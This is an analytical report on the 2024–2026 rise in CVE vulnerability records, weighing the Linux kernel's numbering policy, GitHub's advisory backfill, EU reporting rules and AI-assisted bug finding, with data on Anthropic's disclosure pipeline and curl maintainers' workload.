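The Linux kernel shows how a rule change can affect a vulnerability count. For years the kernel's developers avoided CVE numbers and sometimes even removed them from descriptions of fixes, according to Leemhuis, in *Linux*. Outsiders could still get numbers for kernel flaws, including doubtful ones, and the developers became a CNA in February 2024 to take control of the process. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Kernel Project Becomes CVE Numbering Authority* (2024) quoted the kernel journalist Jonathan Corbet's prediction that "a lot of CVE numbers" would follow. Administrators had to deal with four to six numbered kernel flaws a week before the change and about 55 a week afterwards.

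The Linux kernel team treats almost any bug as a possible security bug because the kernel sits underneath every other program on a computer. The kernel project's *CVEs* explains that developers fixing a bug often cannot tell whether the bug would help an attacker, so the team is deliberately overcautious. It normally issues a CVE number only after the fix is in a supported version of the kernel.

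The documentation describes assigning CVE numbers to "any bugfix" the team identifies, but in practice the team is more selective. Jones (2024), a member of the team, reports in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* that it assigned 863 numbers from 16,514 changes to the kernel, or about 5 percent. In *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, another member, lists what qualifies, including crashes that a user can trigger, memory errors, leaked secrets, lock-ups and ways around a security check. Faults that only make the kernel print a warning also qualify if a user can trigger them, because several billion devices run with a setting that shuts the system down at any warning. Kroah-Hartman says the total would drop greatly without that setting.

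Some serious bugs get no CVE number. Kroah-Hartman thinks bugs that cause data loss or damage filesystems should get one, but reads the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as excluding them.

Jones's and Kroah-Hartman's accounts of the process differ in ways that could affect a count, although Kroah-Hartman says the process has hardly changed since 2024. Jones said that a fix needed votes from all three team members, and that a fix with two votes went to a second review. By February 2026, two votes were enough. Jones also looked for data corruption, which Kroah-Hartman now excludes. The lower voting threshold would raise the number of records and the exclusion would reduce it, but neither account gives figures for either effect.

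Critics objected to both the volume and the quality of the new records. Companies that distribute Linux to businesses complained that their security teams could not review so many. Leemhuis reports that updates are especially hard in places such as hospitals, where certification rules make each one expensive. *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024), published by TuxCare, a company that sells Linux security services, described most of the records as covering trivial bug fixes. After the team published 432 records in two days in July 2026, Peter Gutmann suggested on a security mailing list that this was "malicious compliance", meaning that the team was following the rules so literally that the results were useless. He wrote that the batch might contain one security problem and hundreds of corrected typing errors, and that no one could tell without checking.

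The team's review would reject typing errors, but the broader complaint is fair because the team does not try to say which flaws are dangerous. Its members say they cannot know, because Linux runs on phones, servers and industrial machines, and a bug that attackers cannot reach on one may be easy to exploit on another. Jones adds that the old system gave false comfort, because many companies applied only the fixes with CVE numbers and missed hundreds of others that mattered for security.

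When Leemhuis wrote, the team had withdrawn about a hundred of its first 3,375 numbers, or 3 percent. That low rate is weaker support for the policy than it looks, because outsiders can object to a number but only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel have the authority to dispute it.

Distributors have since adapted. it-daily's *Surge in Linux Kernel CVEs* describes how they automatically compare the files each fix changes with the files they compile, which leaves about a tenth of the records to review. Meissner (2026), who works for the distributor SUSE, said in a reply to Gutmann that the company had "increased automation massively" to cope with the volumes of 2024 and 2025.

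Under the new policy, the team published about 4,450 records in 2024, or 11 percent of the catalogue's total for that year. At the old rate of four to six a week, it would have published 200 to 300. The policy change therefore added roughly 4,200 records, in a year when there was no reason to think the kernel had become much buggier.

Many of those records were also backfill, because a new CNA had to cover flaws that developers had fixed in earlier years. By spring 2025, about 40 percent of the CVE numbers the team had assigned carried years from 2019 to 2023. The team issued more than 1,100 numbers in May 2024 alone, according to TuxCare. That is more than the 863 Jones counted for all the kernel versions released between January and early May, so a good part of May's numbers must have been for older fixes.

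The kernel's growth in 2026 needs a different explanation, because the policy was already two years old by then. Gamblin's 1,022 records for January to April average 60 a week, the same rate Kroah-Hartman gave in February. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), later counted 2,308 for the first half of the year, which leaves nearly 1,300 for May and June, or about 150 a week.

With most of July's batch of 432 records, the team was probably catching up after a quiet start to the month. It had published only a little over 40 records earlier in July, far fewer than its recent pace would suggest. With the batch included, its output for the first 20 days of July was only slightly above the rate for May and June.

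The number of flaws fixed per kernel release also rose. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives an average of about 500 numbered flaws fixed per version across the Linux 6 series, more than 1,000 for version 7.0 and 1,500 for 7.2. No known rule change in 2026 explains a rise of that size, so new findings are the more likely cause. Kroah-Hartman attributes the rise to the growing number of bugs people find with AI.

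Splitting the catalogue by product instead of by issuer changes the ranking. Linux has the most records of any product in Kroah-Hartman's list for the first half of 2026. In Gamblin's table, GitHub, VulDB, Patchstack and MITRE all issued more records than the kernel team, because they assign numbers to flaws in many products. According to Kroah-Hartman, companies such as Microsoft and Apple report only the flaws they consider serious, which would make their products look better than Linux in any list by product.

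### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could also change how many flaws reach the databases. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Under Article 14, they must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. These reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and are not public.

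Under Article 17, once a fix is available, ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the public European vulnerability database if the vulnerability is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. This database is separate from the CVE catalogue, and a publicly known flaw that is under attack will usually have a CVE record already.

The duty also covers too few flaws to change the totals much. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which goes back to 2021, had 1,587 entries at the start of May 2026, while the CVE catalogue gained more than 17,000 records in November. The steep rise in CVE records began in July, two months before the duty applied. A later requirement may have more effect, because from December 2027 manufacturers are due to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

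### GitHub's rise in 2026

The largest change in Gamblin's table, the rise in GitHub's CVE records, is also the hardest case. GitHub's output grew by 10 to 16 percent in each quarter of 2025. At that pace, it would have published about 1,400 records from January to April 2026, a third of the actual number.

Gamblin attributes the rise mainly to record-keeping. According to Gamblin, GitHub enlarged its curation team and ran a campaign to give CVE numbers to advisories that previously had only a GHSA identifier, which GitHub assigns to its own advisories. In this explanation, the catalogue was covering more of the known flaws in open-source software, and the software itself had not become less secure. Gamblin expected the growth to level off once GitHub had worked through the old advisories.

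GitHub did have advisories without CVE numbers to work through. Maintainers can publish an advisory on GitHub with little effort, but getting a CVE number requires an extra request and a wait, so many projects put it off or never ask. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes an extreme example. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks. VulnCheck asked to take on 170 that had no CVE number. One of the project's maintainers replied that GitHub's identifiers were "fine at this stage, thanks", and MITRE refused the bulk request because the procedure was meant for individual vulnerabilities.

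GitHub describes a surge of new reports instead. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) quotes Ficorilli, who leads GitHub's curation team, as saying that vulnerability reports across the site quadrupled in January to March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting and the number of projects they reported on both more than doubled. No person filed more than about 3 percent of the reports, and no project received more than about 7 percent.

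GitHub also reported a nearly tenfold rise in requests for CVE numbers for May, which supports its account. Maintainers make these requests, so a campaign by GitHub's own curators would not have produced them. GitHub had publicly encouraged maintainers to request numbers for new advisories, and they could also have been requesting them for old ones. But it would be a strange coincidence if thousands of maintainers had started tidying up old records in the same months that private reports of new flaws rose more than fivefold.

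GitHub and Gamblin use the word "backfill" differently. When GitHub says its backfill nearly ended in 2025, it means its curators had few old vulnerabilities left to review. Gamblin means assigning CVE numbers to existing advisories. GitHub could have finished the first job and then begun the second, so the 2025 figures do not refute Gamblin.

To settle most of the disagreement, one could compare the date each of the 4,313 CVE records appeared with the date the project first published the linked advisory. If backfill explains at least half of the growth, about 1,800 of the records should belong to advisories already public before 2026. If new reports explain the growth, nearly all the advisories should date from the same few months as their CVE records.

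The details of this comparison matter:

- A short delay is not backfill. Brabandt (2026), who maintains the text editor Vim, reported waiting up to three weeks for GitHub to assign a number. A gap of a few weeks may mean only that GitHub had a queue.
- The date has to come from the project's own advisory. Menasché (2026) distinguishes advisories that begin in a project's repository from those that GitHub imports from NVD. An imported advisory is a copy of an existing CVE record, so its date in GitHub's database cannot show when the flaw first became public.
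- The 2025 records need the same treatment. Otherwise, one would be removing old flaws from one side of the comparison only.
- An advisory can itself be late. If a maintainer publishes one today for a flaw fixed three years ago, only the date of the fix will reveal its age.

The length of the delay between an advisory and its CVE number is not enough by itself to distinguish backfill from new findings. A CVE number issued in April for one of OpenClaw's February advisories would fit Gamblin's description of backfill, since the advisory had existed without a number. But OpenClaw had become popular only weeks before it published those advisories, and the flaws were new discoveries in 2026, so they belong in a count of that year's findings.

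Gamblin uses only the dates on which CVE records entered the catalogue, and acknowledges that these are not discovery dates. The analysis therefore cannot show how much of GitHub's growth was backfill. GitHub's figures do not date the advisories behind its CVE records either, but they show reports, reporters and requests all rising together, which a clean-up of old advisories would not cause. New reports probably explain most of the increase, with backfill and a greater willingness to request CVE numbers explaining some of the rest.

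Later totals are weak evidence of whether reports have leveled off. GitHub had passed 7,000 records for the year by early August, at least 2,700 more in about three months. That would be roughly the same pace as in spring, consistent with the plateau Gamblin predicted. But 7,000 is a minimum, so the pace could be higher, and GitHub's curators were already falling behind in April. A team working at its limit will publish a steady number of records even while its backlog of reports grows.

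## Estimating how much of the 2026 rise comes from AI-assisted bug finding

Changes in record-keeping explain only part of the 2026 rise. The rest is most often attributed to AI, probably correctly, but the evidence is indirect because many CVE records omit how the flaw was found. Published counts of "AI-assisted" finds also generally combine flaws that a model found on its own with flaws that a researcher already suspected and asked a model to confirm.

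### How an agent searches code

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a file search, a compiler and a command line, and chooses its next step from the results. A search for flaws usually goes like this:

1. **Read.** The agent opens the source files and follows data from the points where outsiders can supply it, such as a network connection, to the code that uses it.
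2. **Hypothesise.** It looks for an assumption in the code that an attacker could break.
3. **Test.** It writes an input or a short program that should trigger the flaw, runs it, and checks for a crash or a memory error.
4. **Report.** It describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and often suggests a fix.

One flaw that Anthropic found with its Claude models was in NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encryption. NSS had room for 22 extensions (optional features that two computers agree on when they set up an encrypted connection), but a connection could use 23. An agent could find this by noticing the fixed limit, counting the extensions in the rest of the code, and setting up a connection that used all of them.

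Older scanners mostly search for known patterns of bad code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that instead traces how data moves between files and parts of a program, and gives each finding a severity and confidence rating. In principle, an agent could also work out which malformed file would trigger a flaw like the one OSS-Fuzz missed in libwebp.

On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

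Even so, one agent can miss flaws that another finds. On 24 August 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report in curl. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026), a researcher at the security company AISLE, writes that the company's system had produced 29 reports by 25 August and that six CVE records followed. In November, a new scan by Anthropic found five more flaws that curl's maintainers confirmed. The same code can therefore keep producing records as people search it with different or newer tools.

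### Counting named credits

The most direct way to identify flaws found with AI is to read the credits in CVE records. In April 2026 VulnCheck searched the records for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 matches. Only 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it. The other 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own products or in software that connects to them, so counting every match would have given almost twice the correct number.

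The 40 records included 28 for Firefox and 9 for wolfSSL, an encryption library. Some records credited a group of Anthropic employees "using Claude", and others credited Calif.io, an independent security firm, in collaboration with Anthropic. Each CNA decides what to write in the credits, so a search for one phrase will miss some records.

VulnCheck later added GitHub advisories, notes on Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's own list of findings, and checked advisories by hand. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic as of 9 November, about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 records VulnCheck counted for the year.

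Many organisations besides Anthropic use AI to search for vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery of any kind for a report on the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Epoch AI's table has 34,903 CVE records for those six months, 11,313 more than a year earlier. If all the AI-attributed vulnerabilities had records published in that period, they made up 3 percent of the total and 9 percent of the increase.

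These percentages are best read as minimums. Credits don't show AI use when researchers leave out their tools, or when companies find flaws in their own products, since a company has little reason to credit itself. They also miss flaws that share a record.

Mozilla's Firefox 150, released in April 2026, shows how much it can matter when several flaws share one CVE record. It fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with AI. Gamblin's table lists only 176 CVE records for all Mozilla products from January to April, and at least 28 of those came out in February and March with credits to Anthropic. That leaves at most 148 records for the 271 fixes, and probably far fewer, because Mozilla often puts many memory errors found by its own staff into one record. Counting CVE records would therefore make this search look, at best, about half as productive as it was.

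### Timing, suppliers and statements

Another method is to check whether the number of vulnerability records rose after a new AI tool appeared. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos so they could search important software for flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

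The timing of the rise is consistent with an effect of AI, but it doesn't show how much came from Mythos rather than other tools. Microsoft's and OpenAI's bug-finding systems, MDASH and Daybreak, arrived in May. People were also finding vulnerabilities with AI before Glasswing. On 24 February, Mozilla published 22 Firefox records credited to people using Claude, and private reports to GitHub projects quadrupled in the first quarter.

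Delays between reporting a flaw and publishing it also make AI's share of the rise harder to estimate. Anthropic aims to publish a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, or sooner if there is a fix, with several exceptions. A flaw reported in April might not have a public record until July, when the steep rise began. This timing suggests that Anthropic's reports contributed to the rise, but many other people's findings were entering the catalogue at the same time.

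Looking at suppliers individually can help find AI use that isn't recorded in the credits for vulnerability reports. The Next Web reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and attributed the surge to AI. Google's own staff found most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update, so a count of outside researchers' findings would not include them.

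Large suppliers can account for a noticeable part of the growth. Epoch AI's figures imply 9,756 CVE records for July 2026, about 6,000 more than in an average month from July to November 2025. If each of Oracle's 1,140 extra fixes had a new record that month, Oracle would account for almost a fifth of the difference. But a supplier's total can also rise for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more staff, changing its rules or holding back fixes for a large update. Microsoft's explicit statement makes AI a better-supported explanation for its increase than for Oracle's.

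Statements by people who handle vulnerability reports are useful because these people see details that never reach a public record. Kroah-Hartman attributes the rise in kernel flaws to AI, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) links AI to faster discovery. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the forecasters at FIRST in June named AI-assisted discovery as one cause, along with CNAs clearing backlogs, the growth of GitHub's advisories and the increasing amount of software.

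Such statements rarely include a count. Anthropic and AISLE also sell AI tools, which gives them a reason to emphasise what AI has found. A maintainer has less reason to exaggerate, but may have to guess from a report's style whether its author used AI.

### How 0.5 percent and a majority can both be right

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI search was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", Cornelißen reports. VulnCheck's figure of 0.5 percent is consistent with this because the 442 records are those that can be traced to one company's models and researchers, while Bressers was talking about everyone who searches code with AI.

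The two figures also have different denominators, since the 0.5 percent is a share of all records published in 2026 and the majority is a share of the increase. From January to October 2026, the catalogue gained 49,474 more records than in the same months of 2025. AI would have to account for more than 24,737 of these to make up a majority, about 56 times as many as VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic.

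Nobody has individually identified enough AI-found flaws to make up most of the rise, so the case that AI-assisted bug finding accounts for most of it depends on ruling out other causes. Growth at 2025's rate of 20 percent would have added about 8,500 records from January to November 2026. The actual increase was 63,688, which leaves around 55,000 records to explain.

If AI accounted for less than half of the whole increase, other causes would have to explain more than 23,000 records on top of ordinary growth. Known changes in record-keeping look too small to account for that many. GitHub's entire gain from January to April was 3,528 records, including any backfill, and the kernel team's main rule change was two years old. Unless some other large change went unnoticed, Bressers is probably right about the year as a whole.

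The claim is stronger for July to November, which contributed 82 percent of the increase, than for the first half of the year, when growth was modest and GitHub accounted for a large share of it. The best next test would be to split those five months by CNA, as Gamblin did for the spring. If a few CNAs with new rules produced most of the records, the estimate for AI would have to be lower.

### What happened to Anthropic's 37,966 findings

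Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens between an AI first flagging a possible flaw and the publication of a record for it. The figures cover only open-source software and leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its disclosure dashboard of 2 November:

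| Stage | Number | Drop-off |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 | – |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 31,590 candidates, or 83.2%, not reviewed |
| Findings confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 367 reviewed findings, or 5.8%, not confirmed |
| Findings reported after outside review | 1,862 | 4,147 confirmed findings, or 69.0%, not reported this way |
| Findings reported without outside review | 3,225 | Separate route |
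| All findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Sum of the two routes |
| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 1,452 reports, or 28.5%, not acknowledged |
| Flaws patched | 629 | 4,458 reported findings, or 87.6%, not known to be patched |
| CVE and GitHub identifiers | 733 | Counts identifiers, not findings |

The biggest early drop consists of 31,590 candidates that the outside firms had not reviewed, rather than ones they had rejected. Many of the confirmed findings that had not gone to maintainers were also still waiting to be reported. Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report them all.

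The counts in the table are not all subsets of the ones before them. For example, Anthropic reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, but 3,225 of those skipped the outside review, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The remaining 1,862 amount to 31 percent of the 6,009 findings the firms confirmed. Dividing all 5,087 reports by the 6,009 confirmed findings gives 85 percent, which overstates the share of confirmed findings that reached maintainers through the reviewed route.

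A maintainer can fix a flaw without answering the person who reported it, so patched flaws are not a subset of acknowledged reports either. The 733 identifiers consist of 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories. One finding can have both, and an identifier can exist before there is a patch. At least four findings on the dashboard have two CVE numbers each, including one in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Other flaws have a fix but no identifier, because their maintainers never published an advisory.

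The 629 patches amount to 1.7 percent of the 37,966 candidates, but most candidates had never reached anyone who could patch them. Of the findings that maintainers received, 12.4 percent had a known fix. The eventual rate is probably higher, because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic had reported only 1,596 findings when it opened its public ledger in May.

Anthropic is adding candidates to the queue much faster than it is reporting them. Between May and November, the number of candidates rose by 14,947 and the number of reports by 3,491. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that 23,019 candidates would take about 2.4 years to process at the pace at that time. On those figures, the delay has since grown, although many candidates may not need a report.

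### VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger

Alongside the totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic can reveal the details of a flaw, the entry shows a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the flaw's description. Once the description is published, anyone can check that it matches the hash. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

VulnCheck's harshest complaint is that only 217 of these entries had the status "fixed", 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard shows faster progress, with 629 patched flaws, up from 421 when Garrity (2026) examined it in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in about two months. Anthropic's two numbers are very different, though, and Garrity had already pointed out the mismatch in September.

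VulnCheck also questions the claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were true positives. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates (one of two figures VulnCheck gives) and 419 withdrawn findings, together 28 percent of its entries. But Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, because a flaw is real even if someone else reported it first. It also counts real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the outside firms thought a problem was real, rather than how many new vulnerabilities maintainers received, and it covers only the 17 percent of candidates that the firms reviewed.

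Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, and such a sudden jump suggests that it had only just begun to label duplicates systematically. VulnCheck instead reads the rise as evidence that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That has certainly happened in some cases, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

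The criticism of severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude overestimates severity. Garrity adds that the ledger omits the CVSS details behind each rating, so readers cannot tell why the ratings differ.

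VulnCheck's count of 442 CVE records is also nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. The two lists have different scopes. For example, none of the 28 Firefox records VulnCheck found in April is on the dashboard's published list. An estimate of Anthropic's contribution from the dashboard alone would therefore be closer to 0.25 percent of the year's records than 0.5 percent.

Anthropic had not answered a request for comment on the criticism when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) appeared on 11 November. The definitions on the dashboard are the nearest thing to a reply. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has its own commercial interest, but most of its figures match Anthropic's, and the two disagree mainly about what the figures mean.

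### What the reports do to maintainers

A person has to read each of these reports. In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them, and each report could take from hours to several days. Only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

In October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day over one weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That was around twenty times the earlier rate, though the week was unusually bad. Stenberg spent most of it sorting, fixing and dismissing the reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says all the key maintainers felt overloaded, and gives the "avalanche" as the only reason the project moved low- and medium-severity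 reports into public view. The project hoped other people would help assess the reports and check the fixes.

The main complaint about AI in 2025 was invalid reports. By 2026, the reports more often described real problems. Curl's experience with Anthropic's models shows the change, although the first sample is tiny. Three of the five supposedly confirmed findings that Mythos produced in May were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

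The second test was much larger. In October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers findings from Anthropic's models without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. On 5 November curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

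| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 percent, identified something that needed fixing. Earlier in the assessment, curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck cited this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate. The final verdicts suggest that the discrepancy comes from what counts as a true positive. Counting every real bug gives a rate of 91 percent for curl, close to Anthropic's 94.2 percent, while counting only vulnerabilities gives 11 percent.

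Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of definition. The 31,590 unreviewed candidates would yield nearly 30,000 valid findings at the outside firms' confirmation rate, but about 3,500 vulnerabilities at curl's rate. Neither rate is likely to hold for every project, since people have already searched curl far more thoroughly than most software, and the outside firms gave priority to findings that looked serious.

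Curl's maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they would probably have confirmed more of the 45 reports a year earlier. Stenberg says the confirmation rate was below curl's average for 2026, and the share of ordinary bugs was much higher than the roughly 43 percent seen earlier in the year.

Better reports can mean more work, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to fix a real bug. Stenberg found some suggested patches almost exactly right, but most fixes still took human effort, and the reports were far too long. By 18 November, eleven of the bugs remained unfixed. Many were problems no curl user had ever encountered. AI tools try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and the people running the tools are then eager to call the result a vulnerability.

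Fixing flaws in public also leads researchers to search for more. Whenever curl announces new CVE records, researchers give the fixes to their AI models and look for similar mistakes nearby. After Stenberg wrote in May about the one confirmed flaw Mythos had found, a wave of reports led to 18 CVE records for one curl release, the most in the project's history, according to AISLE (2026). In mid-November, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, listed 18 CVE records again for the next release.

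Curl's maintainers discussed ignoring low-severity flaws but decided against it because the CVE Program allows appeals. If curl refused to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else could assign one. The maintainers can still reject reports of problems that would never affect a real user, and Stenberg intends to do so more often. If other projects do the same, the number of CVE records could fall even if AI tools find as many bugs as before.

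## Judging what a count says about safety

The same rise in the count can come from people searching harder or from programmers writing worse code. More searching could make software safer if someone fixes the flaws found, while worse code makes it more dangerous. Judging safety therefore also requires evidence about how many flaws are left and which ones attackers use.

### Four ways to double a count

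A simple model treats the number of records published in a year as a product of four factors:

records = existing flaws × chance of someone finding a flaw × chance of a found flaw getting a report and a number × records per numbered flaw

Suppose some software contains 10,000 flaws. In a year, people find 10 percent of them, 40 percent of those get a number, and each numbered flaw produces 1.25 records on average because of duplicates like libwebp's. That makes 500 records. The table shows three ways to reach 1,000, using invented numbers throughout:

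| Scenario | Existing flaws | Found | Numbered | Records per flaw | Records | Flaws not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 1.25 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Worse code | 20,000 | 10% | 40% | 1.25 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Harder searching | 10,000 | 20% | 40% | 1.25 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Looser numbering | 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 1.25 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

If the count doubles because the code got worse, attackers have 18,000 flaws left to find, compared with 8,000 if it doubles because people searched harder. Looser numbering can double the count without any change to the software. The causes can also combine, and a 19 percent increase in each of the four factors is enough to double the count.

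The Linux kernel team's 2024 policy raised counts by assigning vulnerability numbers more loosely, while the AI-assisted searches of 2026 raised them mostly because people searched harder. The number of flaws can also grow without programmers getting any worse, because they write more software. APNIC adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny, so part of the rise comes from code that people had largely ignored.

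In practice the factors affect one another. Harder searching, for example, led curl's maintainers to become stricter about which flaws get a number.

### Christey and Martin's four biases

Steve Christey, who worked on the CVE catalogue at MITRE, and Brian Martin, who worked on a rival database, made a similar argument at the Black Hat security conference in 2013. Their talk, *Buying into the Bias*, described four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics:

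- **Selection bias** comes from what researchers choose to examine. A popular product, or one that suits a researcher's tools, gets more attention.
- **Publication bias** comes from what researchers, suppliers and databases choose to publish.
- **Abstraction bias** comes from how a database divides flaws into records. One database may give five related bugs five entries while another gives them one.
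- **Measurement bias** comes from mistakes or differences in judging a flaw, for example its severity.

Selection, publication and abstraction bias correspond to the last three factors in the model. Measurement bias matters mainly for charts of severe flaws. For instance, Anthropic's Claude and the maintainers who received its reports rated the severity of the same findings very differently.

These biases are worst in comparisons between products. Microsoft might publish fewer records than the Linux kernel team because its software has fewer flaws, because fewer outsiders can read its code, or because it does not assign identifiers to minor flaws. The totals alone do not show which of these explanations apply.

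Projects that share code can count its vulnerabilities differently. Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that keeps programs apart in separate virtual machines, which run on a layer of software called Xen. De Gregorio (2026) reports in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* that the Qubes developers list only 113 of 464 Xen advisories as affecting their system. One of their rules excludes flaws that only let an attacker crash the whole machine. That rule is sensible for a project focused on keeping programs apart, but someone who runs a web server on Xen would want to know about those flaws.

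### Does finding flaws use them up?

Searching for flaws makes software safer only if there are few enough that fixing the ones found noticeably reduces the number left. Eric Rescorla tested for this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), using records from ICAT, the US government database that preceded NVD. If fixes were noticeably reducing the number of flaws, people should find fewer in a given release as it ages. Rescorla found no clear decline and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, publishing a flaw would tell attackers about it without noticeably reducing the number left for them to find.

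The age of a release is a rough measure, though, because much of its code comes from earlier releases. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) instead traced flaws to when they entered the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. The study covered fifteen releases over seven and a half years. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87, or 62 percent, were already present in the earliest release. Reports of these old flaws showed a statistically significant decline over the period, but it was slow, since half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

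This is better evidence for depletion than Rescorla's was against it, because it follows a fixed body of code. But nobody recorded how hard people were searching, and reports would also have slowed if researchers had lost interest in the old code.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) used the change histories of large open-source projects to estimate how long a faulty line of code lasts before it is repaired. The average was around four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. These averages include only flaws that have been found, so they leave out the ones that last longest. With lifetimes this long, many of the records published in 2026 probably describe mistakes made years earlier, so the 2026 count is weak evidence about the quality of recent code.

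A flat count does not establish how safe software is either. De Gregorio examined the 109 security bulletins that Qubes published from 2011 to August 2025. The rate almost tripled from early 2015, then showed no significant trend after 2018. De Gregorio also fitted S-shaped curves, in which the running total of discoveries rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as undiscovered flaws run out. The curves described the past well but did not forecast the next year significantly better than a simple average of the previous three years. The comparison used only ten forecasts, so it could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the level at which a fitted curve flattens as the total number of flaws in the software.

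Cisco Talos expects the 2026 surge to subside. Dontje (2026) writes in *There's only so much code* that most of the new flaws come from old code in large, well-known products, and that AI tools can check new code before release. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes the precedent Talos relies on, which is format string flaws. These flaws let an outsider's text control how a program prints its output. Researchers recognised them as a new class in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined.

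The precedent of format string flaws is only partly convincing, because they were a single kind of mistake that programmers could learn to avoid. Talos itself says that AI is finding many known kinds of flaw more efficiently, rather than a new kind, so no single lesson will stop programmers from making them. The forecast depends more on the claim that programmers will use AI to check new code, which is plausible but hard to measure so far.

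If Talos is right, the count could return to its old level even though the software has become much safer. Suppose again that software contains 10,000 flaws, that searchers find and fix 10 percent of them a year, and that programmers add 1,000 new ones. Discoveries stay at 1,000 a year indefinitely. Now suppose better tools raise the share found to 20 percent:

| Year | Flaws at the start | Flaws found that year |
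|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 8,200 | 1,640 |
| 5 | 7,048 | 1,410 |
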